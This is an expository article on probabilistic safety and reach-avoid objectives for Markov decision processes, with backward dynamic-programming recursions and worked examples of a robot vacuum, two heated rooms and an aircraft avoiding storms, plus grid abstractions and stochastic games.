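# Probabilistic safety objectives: planning to reach a target set or stay in a safe region for N steps

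## What a probability-of-success objective is

Under a probabilistic safety objective, a planner (a program that decides what a machine does next) chooses actions to maximise the probability that the whole run is acceptable. The designer decides beforehand which runs are acceptable. For example, a room may have to stay between two temperatures for the next few hours, or an aircraft may have to arrive without first crossing a storm. Each run either passes or fails, with no partial credit. The more familiar approach, which gives every step a reward and maximises the expected total, can favour different behaviour.

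### States, actions and policies

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner in a hall has to get back to its charging dock, and there is a puddle of water near the dock. The robot is always in one of four places: hall, kitchen, puddle or dock. In the hall it has two options.

- The short way skirts the puddle. With probability 0.8 the robot arrives at the dock, with probability 0.1 its wheels slip and it is still in the hall one step later, and with probability 0.1 it ends up in the water.
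- The long way goes through the kitchen, which the robot reaches with probability 0.9 (otherwise it is still in the hall). From the kitchen it gets to the dock with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is.

When the robot is in the puddle, it moves to the dock on the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays in the puddle. Once it reaches the dock, it stays there.

This is a Markov decision process, a model in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses each action from what the robot has observed so far. It can be as simple as "always take the short way", or it can depend on the history and the time left. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the horizon N is the fixed number of steps the objective covers. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain. The model then reduces,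 as de Alfaro explains in *The Verification of Probabilistic Systems Under Memoryless Partial-Information Policies is Hard*, to an ordinary stochastic system in which any event has a defined probability.

### From one trajectory to a set of them

Write a trajectory as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_N)$ and the history up to step t as $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$. Under a policy $\pi$ the trajectory has probability

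$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{N-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of starting in $s_0$. Each step then contributes the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. If the robot always takes the short way and N = 2, the trajectory "hall, slip, hall, dock" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because the start and the choices are certain and contribute factors of 1. For any fixed sequence of actions, the products add up to 1 over all possible state sequences; *Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) proves this by summing out the states from last to first.

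Now let G be the set of acceptable trajectories. The objective is the total probability of that set:

$$J_G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau \in G} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{1}_G(\tau)].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_G(\tau)$ equals 1 if the trajectory lies in G and 0 otherwise. The second equality holds because the indicator's average over trajectories is the probability of G. (With continuous states, such as temperatures, the sum becomes an integral.) *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an objective more generally as any measurable function that assigns a number to a trajectory, and the objective's value as the expectation of that number. Both a discounted sum of rewards and the indicator of an acceptable set are such functions.

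### The three standard sets

Most of the literature works with three choices of G. Let K be the safe region and T the target set.

- **Stay safe for N steps:** $s_t \in K$ for every t from 0 to N.
- **Reach the target by step N:** $s_j \in T$ for some j ≤ N.
- **Reach the target before any unsafe state:** $s_j \in T$ for some j ≤ N, and $s_k \in K$ for every k < j.

The probability of the first set is the safety probability. Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, write its indicator as a product, $\prod_{k=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_k)$, which is zero if the state is outside $K$ at any step. The product form also lets them compute the probability backwards from the last step. The probability of the third set is the reach-avoid probability, as Soudjani and Abate define it in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Computation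 for Partially Degenerate Stochastic Processes*. Its condition applies only until the machine reaches the target, so a run still counts as a success if the machine fails one step later. A designer who wants to exclude such runs has to define a different set.

For the vacuum cleaner, with the puddle as the only unsafe state and N = 2, the sums come out as follows.

| Acceptable set | Always the short way | Always the long way |
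|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the puddle | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Reach the dock | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Reach the dock before touching the puddle | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The difference between 0.93 and 0.88 is the probability that the robot rolls through the water and still gets home. The long route does better on safety, but so would standing still, if the robot had that option, because a pure safety objective doesn't reward reaching a destination.

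The best policy depends on the horizon as well as the set. With N = 3, always taking the short way gives a reach-avoid probability of 0.888, and always taking the long way gives 0.936. The best policy achieves 0.952 by trying the long way first and switching to the short way if the robot is still in the hall after one step. Because the best action in a given state can change with the number of steps remaining, Abate and colleagues define a policy as a sequence of rules, one for each time step.

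The three sets are close relatives. A run fails to stay safe exactly when it reaches the unsafe region, so the safety probability is 1 minus the probability of reaching the complement of K. And reaching a target is the reach-avoid problem with the entire state space as the safe region, as Soudjani and Abate observe. A method that computes reach-avoid probabilities for a fixed policy therefore covers all three. (For optimisation one has to swap maximising for minimising when passing to the complement.)

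### Sets that involve actions or order

Nothing in the definition restricts G to conditions on states. One could require the robot to reach the dock by step N without ever taking the short way. Since the robot controls its own actions, any policy that never picks the short way meets that half of the condition with certainty, and the best remaining probability for N = 2 is 0.72. A prohibition of this kind merely strikes an option off the list. "Take the short way at most once" is harder, because the robot now has to know whether it has already used up its allowance. (For N = 3 this rule costs a little: the best probability of reaching the dock dry falls from 0.952 to 0.944.)

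Conditions on the order of events raise the same difficulty. Suppose the robot must clean the kitchen before it docks, and the only way in or out of the kitchen is through the hall. When the robot is in the hall, it should head for the kitchen if the kitchen is still dirty and for the dock if it is clean. The state "hall" doesn't include whether the kitchen is clean, so a policy that depends only on the current place and the time cannot distinguish the two cases.

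The remedy is to add a memory variable m to the state, equal to 0 until the robot visits the kitchen and 1 from then on. The enlarged state is the pair (s, m), so the model now has eight states instead of four. The transition probabilities for s stay the same, and m follows its fixed update rule. "Visit A before B", in the sense of visiting both in that order, is now an ordinary reach-avoid problem in which the robot must reach (dock, 1) without first reaching (dock, 0). The memory is needed only because the robot must still visit B after A. If it only had to visit A without visiting B first, A would be the target, B would be the unsafe state, and the original model would be enough.

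This trick works for any G when the horizon is fixed and there are finitely many states and actions, because the planner can store the entire history. But the number of histories grows exponentially with N, so the method is practical only when a short summary of the past is enough. *Markov decision processes and regular events* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1998) uses regular sets, roughly those that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise, to describe the desirable histories of a Markov decision process, and gives algorithms for constructing optimal policies. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022) defines the matching class of policies, called finite-memory policies, as those that a finite-state automaton can represent.

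Staying safe requires no such memory. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove that, under mild continuity conditions, a deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the time can achieve the highest possible safety probability. They also leave past actions out of their definition of a policy because safety, as they define it, depends only on the states.

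### One step or the whole trajectory

"The system is safe with probability 0.999" can refer to each step or to the whole run. If it refers to each step, and failures at different steps are independent, the probability of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. To raise that probability to 0.99, the risk of failure at each step would have to be about one in 100,000.

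If failures at different steps are not independent, a limit on the failure probability at each step barely constrains the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. If one run in a thousand is unsafe at every step and the rest are always safe, each step is safe with probability 0.999, and so is the whole trajectory. If instead every run fails at exactly one of its thousand steps, chosen uniformly at random, each step is still safe with probability 0.999, but no run is safe throughout. A probability-of-success objective avoids this ambiguity because it sums the probabilities of the whole trajectories in G, which already account for correlations between steps. A limit on the probability that a failure occurs at one or more steps is called a joint chance constraint.

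The same arithmetic explains why N is normally finite. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming*, remark that a stochastic system that runs forever will in general leave any bounded constraint set with probability 1. Laurenti and Lahijanian distinguish two cases more precisely. Either the safe region contains a smaller region that the system never leaves once inside, and the question becomes whether the system gets there safely, or the safety probability over an infinite horizon is zero. Additive Gaussian noise puts a system in the second case, since a large enough shock will eventually occur.

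Another reason to fix N arises when the machine has to learn the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues consider objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that an algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high probability and after finitely many trials, only if the objective is always settled within some fixed number of steps. In their counterexample, two actions look identical almost all the time, but with a tiny probability p one leads permanently to a good state and the other to a bad one. In n trials the learner sees such a transition with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n$. For p equal to one in a million and n = 1,000 that is about 0.001, so the learner almost always has to guess. A wrong guess leads to the bad state with probability 1 over an infinite run, but with a probability of only about one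 in 10,000 over 100 steps.

### The largest probability or a large enough one

A planner can maximise the probability of success, or it can require only that the probability meet a threshold. Abate and colleagues define a "maximally safe" policy as one that achieves the highest possible safety probability from every starting state in the safe region. Such a policy always exists when the number of available actions is finite, but may not exist otherwise. Even the highest achievable probability may be only 0.6. For the threshold objective, they define the set of starting states from which some policy keeps the system safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

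The threshold version is a yes-or-no question: given a number p, can the player ensure success with probability at least p? *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) states it this way and treats maximising an expected value as a separate problem. The vacuum cleaner cannot reach the dock dry with probability at least 0.95 when N = 2, but it can when N = 3. When a threshold is achievable, several policies often meet it, and the designer can choose among them by fuel use or speed. Maximising the probability rules out this kind of trade-off, because a policy that is 0.001 more likely to succeed is preferred to one that uses half the fuel.

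### Where the idea came from

This objective developed in both computer science and control theory. In computer science it grew out of model checking, the automatic verification that a system meets a formal specification. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis published the first version of their work on regular events in 1990, and *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems* (Bianco and de Alfaro, 1995) dealt with systems that have both random outcomes and nondeterministic choices. In control theory, *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Amin, Abate and colleagues, 2006) recast safety verification as an optimal control problem for a Markov process. Abate and colleagues developed the approach further in 2008, modeling their proof on an older textbook treatment of control with multiplicative costs. Ramponi and colleagues later connected the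 two fields through Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, a standard language of model checking. Its "bounded until" operator can express the requirement that, with probability at least 0.9, Ψ will become true within 10 steps and Φ will hold until then. Ramponi and colleagues showed that a dynamic-programming recursion computes the probability of that event, and that reach-avoid problems from control are special cases of such formulas.

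## Keeping two rooms warm: the probability of staying in a safe region

The heating problem that Abate and colleagues solved in 2008 shows how to compute a safety probability and the policy that maximises it. Two adjacent rooms each have a heater, but only one heater can run at a time. The surroundings are at 6 °C. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours. Every ten minutes the controller reads the two temperatures and decides whether to heat room 1, room 2 or neither.

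### How the temperatures move

The state consists of the heater mode (room 1, room 2 or off) and the two temperatures. Over one ten-minute step the temperature of room 1 follows

$$x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + 0.022\,(x_2(t) - x_1(t)) + 0.0167\,(6 - x_1(t)) + 0.8\,h_1(t) + n_1(t).$$

The second term is the heat that flows in from room 2, and the third is the loss to the surroundings. The factor $h_1$ is 1 when the heater in room 1 is on and 0 otherwise. The last term is a normally distributed random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 0.06, so its standard deviation is about 0.24 °C. Room 2 follows the same equation with a slightly stronger heater (0.933 in place of 0.8).

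With both rooms at 20 °C, an unheated room loses about 0.23 °C per step, roughly one standard deviation of the noise. The two rooms together lose 0.47 °C, so one heater has to run a little more than half the time. The heaters have enough capacity, but timing them is difficult. When the controller orders a switch to another mode, the switch happens with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the mode stays the same, and with probability 0.1 the system enters the third mode instead. Even a successful switch affects the temperatures only from the following step. If both heaters are off, room 1 is at 17.7 °C and room 2 is at 20 °C, room 1 will be below 17.5 °C ten minutes later with probability 0.41, whatever the controller does now. If room 1 starts at 18.5 °C instead, that probability is below 1 in 2,000.

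An ordinary thermostat is bad at keeping a room within a safe temperature range. Amin and colleagues simulated one that turned the heater in a single room on below 70 °F and off above 80 °F, and some runs left that range. With their parameters, a room at 70 °F loses about 6 °F in a minute if the heater is off, so a thermostat that waits until the room reaches the limit switches on the heater too late. In *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Katoen and colleagues compared nine thermostat settings for two rooms, and in their plots a threshold in the middle of the range with sharp switching appeared safest. But these are fixed rules, and testing a few of them does not show how much better the best possible policy would be.

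### Working backwards from the last step

Let K be the safe region: both temperatures in range, in any heater mode. The safety probability is the expectation of a product of indicators, and the first factor of that product can be split off:

$$\prod_{j=t}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_j) = \mathbf{1}_K(s_t)\prod_{j=t+1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_j).$$

Write $V_t(s)$ for the highest achievable probability that the state lies in K at every step from t to N, given that it is s at step t. At the last step there is nothing left to decide, so $V_N(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)$. At an earlier step, a state outside K makes the whole product zero. If s is inside K, the first factor is 1, and the distribution of everything that follows depends only on s and the action. Averaging over the next state gives

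$$V_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\,\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big].$$

This is dynamic programming, and $V$ is the value function. The recursion runs from $t = N-1$ down to 0, and $V_0(s_0)$ is the highest probability of staying safe from the starting state $s_0$. Choosing a maximising action for every state and step gives a maximally safe policy. For the two rooms, this takes 60 sweeps over the states, even though there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences of 60 commands.

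Inserting the best later value before choosing the present action is the step that needs justification. It works because $V_{t+1}$ enters the average with non-negative weights, so a better chance of staying safe from the next state can never worsen the chance from this one. The proof by Abate and colleagues uses this monotonicity. Without the maximum, the same formula evaluates any given policy. A small change to the formula adds a target to reach, and replacing the equation with suitable inequalities gives certificates, which bound $V$ without computing it.

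One can also work with the probability of failure. The quantity $\max_{0 \le j \le N} \mathbf{1}_{K^c}(s_j)$, where $K^c$ is everything outside K, is 1 if the run leaves the safe region at any step. The lowest achievable probability of exit, W, satisfies $W_N = \mathbf{1}_{K^c}$ and

$$W_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_{K^c}(s) + \mathbf{1}_K(s)\,\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[W_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big].$$

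If $W_{t+1} = 1 - V_{t+1}$, then minimising the expectation of $W_{t+1}$ is the same as maximising that of $V_{t+1}$, so $W_t = 1 - V_t$. This relation holds at step N, so by backward induction it holds at every step, and both recursions select the same actions. The maximum over time is essential because a sum would count the unsafe steps, giving a run with five of them five times the weight of a run with one.

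### The computed answer

The value function also gives the maximal safe set at level 1 − ε, the set of starting states that meet that threshold:

$$S^*(\varepsilon) = \{\, s : V_0(s) \ge 1-\varepsilon \,\}.$$

Abate and colleagues drew these sets for a start with both heaters off, at nine levels from 0.5 to 0.97. The sets are nested regions in the square of possible temperatures, shrinking as the level rises. From some starting temperatures, then, the rooms stay in range for the full ten hours with probability at least 0.97, despite the faulty switching. The regions are lopsided because the cold surroundings tend to lower the temperatures. In simulations under the best policy, most runs drifted towards the middle of the square, and the runs that left it had started near its edge.

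At each step, the policy maps the heater mode and the two temperatures to a command. When the heater is off, the first step's map divides the square into three regions, one for each command. The maps for later steps look very similar until the last few. At the final decision the command doesn't matter, since a switch affects the temperatures only one step later. Abate and colleagues conclude that using the first map throughout is nearly as safe as following the full sequence of 60.

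The size of the safe set also depends on which actions the controller can take. In *Computational Approaches to Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Amin and colleagues (2007) applied the same recursion to three rooms that share one heater. With 13 possible switching actions, the set of starting temperatures with a safety probability of at least 0.95 shrank as the number of remaining steps grew. When they removed some of those actions, the set shrank faster and eventually became empty. Beyond that horizon, no switching policy using the remaining actions could achieve a safety probability of 0.95 from any starting temperature.

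A maximally safe policy exists here because the list of commands is finite. There would be none for a valve that can take any setting u from 0 to 1, where the probability of staying safe is u, except that the valve jams when fully open and the probability drops to 0. Settings of 0.99 and 0.999 get closer to certainty, but no setting reaches it. Abate and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that, for every state, step and threshold λ, the set of actions whose expected next value is at least λ be compact (closed and bounded). The valve violates this condition because, for λ = 0.5, the set contains every setting from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Lacking a maximally safe policy matters little in practice, because their proof also shows that for any positive tolerance, some policy comes within that tolerance of the best value from all starting states at once.

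### A two-state example by hand

Suppose a machine has two safe states, A and B, and a failed state that it never leaves. In A there is only one action, which keeps the machine in A with probability 0.9 and moves it to B with probability 0.1. In B there are two actions.

- "Recover" leads to A with probability 0.7 and to failure with probability 0.3.
- "Hold" keeps the machine in B with probability 0.8 and leads to failure with probability 0.2.

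With no steps left, both safe states have value 1. With one step left, "recover" succeeds with probability 0.7 and "hold" with probability 0.8, so "hold" is better. With two steps left, "recover" is worth 0.7 × 1, because a single step from A is always safe. "Hold" is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the machine faces the same risk again. The table continues the recursion.

| Steps left | Value of A | "Recover" in B | "Hold" in B | Best action in B |
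|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | hold |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.64 | recover |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.686 | 0.56 | recover |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.666 | 0.549 | recover |

As with the vacuum cleaner, the best action depends on the time left, so a policy based only on the state has a lower probability of staying safe. Starting from A, always choosing "recover" gives a probability of 0.943 over three steps, compared with 0.952 for the policy that switches to "hold" at the end.

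The switch happens because the objective ignores everything after step N. On the last step, "hold" is more likely to avoid failure, but it leaves the machine in the worse of the two safe states. If the machine then had to run for three more steps, the overall probability of success would be 0.8 × 0.686 ≈ 0.55 with "hold" and 0.7 × 0.952 ≈ 0.67 with "recover". For the same reason, a pair of rooms that ends the ten hours at 17.51 °C with the heaters off counts as a complete success.

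### Asking for a good final state

The designer can fix this by making the final state part of the specification. Abate and colleagues point out that the safe region may change from step to step, and the recursion then uses the region that applies at each step. The designer can therefore choose a smaller final set F inside K and start from $V_N = \mathbf{1}_F$. If F contains only A in the example, then in B "hold" is worth 0 on the last step and "recover" is worth 0.7, and "recover" is best however many steps remain. Runs that end in B now count as failures, so the reported probability over three steps from A falls from 0.952 to 0.855.

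Ideally F is a set that the machine never has to leave, which the literature calls an absorbing set. Laurenti and Lahijanian found that a machine without one has no chance of staying safe forever. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves this for a fixed policy, under conditions that ensure the infinite-horizon safety probability attains its maximum at some state. At such a state, the average safety probability over the next states must equal the maximum. No next state can exceed the maximum, so (apart from events of probability zero) every next state must attain it too, and the machine never leaves the set of states with maximum safety probability. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for systems in which a controller chooses the actions.

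The problem then splits into reaching the absorbing set safely within N steps and staying there. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes methods that use this split to bound the infinite-horizon safety probability from below. It also lists computing absorbing sets for systems with continuous states as an open problem.

The normally distributed (Gaussian) noise rules out an absorbing set for the two rooms, but a final set F can still extend the period of safety. If F consists of the states with a ten-hour safety probability of at least 0.97, a run that ends in F can stay safe for another ten hours with at least that probability. If the designer has no natural choice of F, a longer horizon has much the same effect, because it delays the last steps, where the policy neglects what happens after the horizon. The controller can also recompute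 the policy as time passes, so that it never reaches those steps.

### From continuous temperatures to a grid

The two-state example needed one number per state and time step. Temperatures vary continuously, so $V_t$ has infinitely many values, and it rarely has a formula. Abate, Amin and colleagues approximate it on a grid in three stages.

1. Divide the safe temperature range into small cells and pick one representative point in each.
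2. For every representative point, heater mode and command, compute the probability of landing in each cell on the next step. Whatever probability is left over belongs to leaving the safe region.
3. Run the recursion on this finite model, and give every temperature in a cell the value of its representative point.

How wrong can the result be? Let δ be the largest distance between two points of the same cell, and suppose the value function changes by at most L per degree inside K. Each backward step then introduces an error of at most Lδ, because the method replaces a temperature with its representative point. The step also inherits an average of the errors from the step after it, and an average is no larger than the largest of them. Over N steps the total is at most

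$$N L \delta.$$

Abate, Katoen and colleagues prove this for systems without a controller, with

$$L = m h_1 + \lambda\,\big(h_2 + (m-1)h_3\big).$$

Here m is the number of modes and λ is the volume of the safe range (an area, for two rooms). The three constants $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ limit how quickly the switching probabilities, the temperature density within a mode and the density after a switch can vary with the current temperature. The same bound holds for the value computed with a controller. The loss from using the policy read off the grid can be larger. Summing the terms that Abate, Amin and colleagues give for it yields N(N + 1)Lδ, which grows with the square of the horizon, although they describe the growth as linear.

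A designer can use such a bound to guarantee a minimum safety probability for the real system. If the error is at most 0.01, any starting state with a grid value of at least 0.96 has a true safety probability of at least 0.95.

The bound is useless for the two rooms. Their parameters give L ≈ 390 per degree, so with 45 cells per side, each 0.1 °C wide, NLδ is more than 3,000, although the error of a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 would require about 15 million intervals per room. The computed values settle with far fewer intervals. Abate, Amin and colleagues tried four grids, and the highest level on their maps was 0.8 with 9 cells per side, 0.9 with 18, and 0.97 with both 36 and 45. The agreement between the two finest grids is good evidence that the values have settled, but not proof. A coarse grid can be misleading, as the difference between 0.8 and 0.97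 shows.

The bound does not extend to an infinite horizon by letting N grow. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) explains that keeping the error in the one-step probabilities small generally does not limit the error in the infinite-horizon result, because even a tiny risk at every step makes eventual failure certain.

### The cost of another room

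Each added room multiplies the number of cells. Abate, Katoen and colleagues measured this on a benchmark where each room has its own heater and thermostat. With h rooms and l temperature intervals per room, there are $2^h l^h + 1$ states, because each room has two heater settings and l intervals, and one extra state represents failure. The figures below are for five intervals per room and 50 steps, on a desktop computer of the time.

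| Rooms | States | Entries in the transition matrix | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 121 | 0.08 seconds |
| 2 | 101 | 10,201 | 0.21 seconds |
| 3 | 1,001 | about 1 million | 12.6 seconds |
| 4 | 10,001 | about 100 million | 32 minutes |
| 5 | 100,001 | about 10 billion | 10.8 hours |

Five intervals per room is very coarse, but refining the grid also increases computing time sharply. For two rooms, going from 5 to 50 intervals raised the time from 0.21 seconds to 54 minutes. A longer horizon adds very little time. With two rooms and ten intervals, 10 steps took 1.53 seconds and 5,000 steps took 1.66, because the program spends most of its time building the transition matrix, which it does only once. If the designer also wants a fixed guaranteed accuracy, the cells must get finer as rooms are added, and memory use grows faster than exponentially. Extra requirements can also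 add states. For example, limiting how often the heaters switch requires a counter in the state, which multiplies the number of states again.

In *An approximate dynamic programming approach to probabilistic reachability for stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues avoided storing a value for every cell by fitting a small neural network to the value function at each step. They used 300 sample points per heater mode, placing more of them near the edge of the safe range, where they expected the safety probability to drop. For two rooms and 300 two-minute steps, gridding took 212 seconds with 18 cells per side and 6,265 seconds with 72. The network took 22 and 45 seconds. But it has no error bound, and its errors can build up from one step to the next. In the plots of the safety probability, the axis starts at 0.7 for the network and at 0 for the grid, so the network probably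 overestimated this probability near the edge, where accuracy matters most.

More recent work keeps the grid and makes the guarantee tighter. An interval Markov decision process stores lower and upper limits on each transition probability that hold for every point in the cell, instead of a single probability computed from a representative point. The recursion then assumes the least favourable probabilities within those limits, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true value. The limits can still allow behaviour that is impossible in the real system. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, give an example in which the real system enters one of two particular cells with probability at least 1/5, while the intervals allow a probability of zero for both. They add limits on the probability of entering groups of cells, which excludes such cases and gives tighter bounds from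 the same grid. They still name the explosion in the number of states as a weakness of existing methods.

In a large building, each room exchanges heat with only a few neighbours, so one can build a small model for each room and combine the guarantees. *MDP Abstractions from Data* (2023) does this for 100 rooms arranged in a circle, with models estimated from data and a separate controller for each room. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) treats a ten-room building, but it guarantees only that the mean temperature of every room lies between 18 and 21.8 °C, which is much weaker than a guarantee on the probability of staying in that range. A room that is at 17 °C in half of the runs and at 22.5 °C in the other half meets this guarantee, with a mean of 19.75 °C, but is never within the range.

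## Flying to a target past hazards: the reach-avoid probability

A heating controller only has to keep rooms in range, but an aircraft also has to reach a destination while avoiding storms whose movement can't be predicted exactly. In *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles* (2011), Summers, Kamgarpour, Lygeros and Tomlin maximise the reach-avoid probability when the unsafe region is random and changes over time. Earlier work had fixed that region in advance. The recursion is easiest to follow if we first assume that the storm stays still.

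### Arriving by step N, or being there at step N

Let the target set T lie inside the safe region K. Summers and Lygeros set out two versions of the problem in 2010. In the usual reach-avoid problem, the aircraft may reach T at any step up to N. In the other version, it must stay in K throughout and be in T at step N.

For arrival by step N, the indicator of success is a sum of products:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{N}\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{j-1}\mathbf{1}_{K\setminus T}(s_i)\Big)\mathbf{1}_T(s_j).$$

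The term for step j equals 1 if the aircraft arrives at step j and was safe, but not yet at the target, at every earlier step. At most one term can equal 1, because an aircraft arrives for the first time only once. The expectation of the sum is therefore the reach-avoid probability, and the backward recursion for its largest value is

$$V^{\text{by}}_N = \mathbf{1}_T,\qquad V^{\text{by}}_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_T(s) + \mathbf{1}_{K\setminus T}(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{by}}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big].$$

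A state in the target has value 1 whatever happens later, and an unsafe state has value 0. Only the values of the other states need to be computed.

If the aircraft has to be at the target at step N, the indicator is a single product, $\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\mathbf{1}_K(s_i)\,\mathbf{1}_T(s_N)$, and the recursion is

$$V^{\text{at}}_N = \mathbf{1}_T,\qquad V^{\text{at}}_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{at}}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big].$$

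This is the safety recursion from the heating problem with T as the required final set. Passing through the target early earns nothing here.

The two versions can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a survey plane must photograph a site beside a storm, with N = 2. The plane is always in one of three states: en route, over the site (the target), or in the storm (unsafe, with no way out). While the plane is en route, the pilot has two options.

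- "Go" takes the plane to the site with probability 0.8 and into the storm with probability 0.1. Otherwise the plane is still en route one step later.
- "Hold" keeps the plane en route with certainty.

Over the site, the pilot has no choice of action. On the next step, the wind carries the plane into the storm with probability 0.5, and otherwise the plane stays where it is.

| Policy | Over the site by step 2 | Over the site at step 2 |
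|---|---|---|
| Go whenever en route | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Hold once, then go | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Going at once gives the plane a second try if it is still en route after the first, so it reaches the site with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. But half of the planes that arrive at step 1 are in the storm at step 2, so the probability of being over the site at step 2 is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48. Each policy in the table is optimal for the version in which it scores higher, so the pilot should go if one photograph is enough and hold if the plane has to be over the site at a fixed time.

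A policy's probability of success is never higher when the plane must be at the target at step N than when it only has to arrive by step N, since a plane that is at the target at the end has reached it. The best values of the two versions are equal if some action is certain to keep the plane at the target. For the same reason, a programmer can compute the first version with the second recursion by altering the model so that the plane never leaves the target. The altered model is wrong about what happens after arrival, but that part of the flight doesn't affect the first version.

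### Storms that move

A moving storm makes the indicator of the safe region random. The simplest case is a hazard that takes a new position at every step, independently of its earlier positions and of the aircraft. Let $c_t(s)$ be the probability that position s is clear of hazards at step t. Because the hazards at different steps are independent, the average of a product of indicators is the product of their averages, and the recursion for arrival by step N becomes

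$$V_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_T(s) + \big(1-\mathbf{1}_T(s)\big)\,c_t(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big].$$

The state doesn't include the storm, so the problem is no larger than with a fixed hazard. An aircraft that must cross three sectors, each independently blocked with probability 0.1, gets through with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

Real storms persist somewhat, so the pilot can gain by watching them. Suppose the aircraft is circling at a waypoint, and the only way to its destination is through a gap between two mountains. It needs one step to enter the gap and another to reach the destination. If the gap is clear now, a storm blocks it one step later with probability 0.1. If a storm blocks the gap now, the gap is clear one step later with probability 0.2. In the long run, a storm blocks the gap a third of the time.

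A planner who knows only this long-run figure expects to get through with probability 2/3 and sees no reason to wait. A planner who includes the storm in the state can wait when the gap is blocked. If the gap is clear, the aircraft should go, and it succeeds with probability 0.9. If the gap is blocked, going immediately succeeds with probability 0.2, and waiting one step first raises this to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. With N = 4 the aircraft can wait twice, which raises the probability to 0.45. Averaged over the storm's long-run behaviour, the probability of success is 0.75 for the planner who watches the gap, compared with 0.67 for the one who doesn't.

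Adding a storm with a thousand possible positions to the model multiplies the number of states by a thousand, and a second such storm does so again. Two years after the aircraft paper, Summers, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013) let the target be random as well in *Stochastic system controller synthesis for reachability specifications encoded by random sets*. They used special structure in the random sets to keep the computation manageable in high dimensions.

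### Planning against an adversary

A probability distribution is a reasonable model of the wind. It is a less convincing model of another pilot's intentions, or of an attacker's. Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, therefore added a second player who tries to make the aircraft fail. The longer treatment by Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, contains the full proof. At each step the controller picks an action a, the adversary observes a and picks a disturbance d, and chance settles the rest. The recursion gains a minimum:

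$$V_t(s) = \mathbf{1}_T(s) + \mathbf{1}_{K\setminus T}(s)\,\max_a \min_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a,\ d_t=d\big].$$

Ding and colleagues prove that $V_0(s_0)$ is the highest success probability that any policy can guarantee against every strategy of the adversary. They assume that both players choose from closed and bounded sets of actions and the transition probabilities vary continuously with those actions. Finite sets of actions meet these conditions.

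The reach-avoid probability can depend on whether the adversary sees the controller's choice before moving. Suppose an aircraft can pass a mountain on the left or the right, and the adversary can block one side. An adversary that sees the choice first blocks that side, and the aircraft never gets through. If both choose at the same moment, a pilot who tosses a coin gets through half the time. Ding and colleagues let the adversary see the controller's choice first because this suits worst-case engineering and means the controller never needs to randomise. They acknowledge that the guarantee is conservative.

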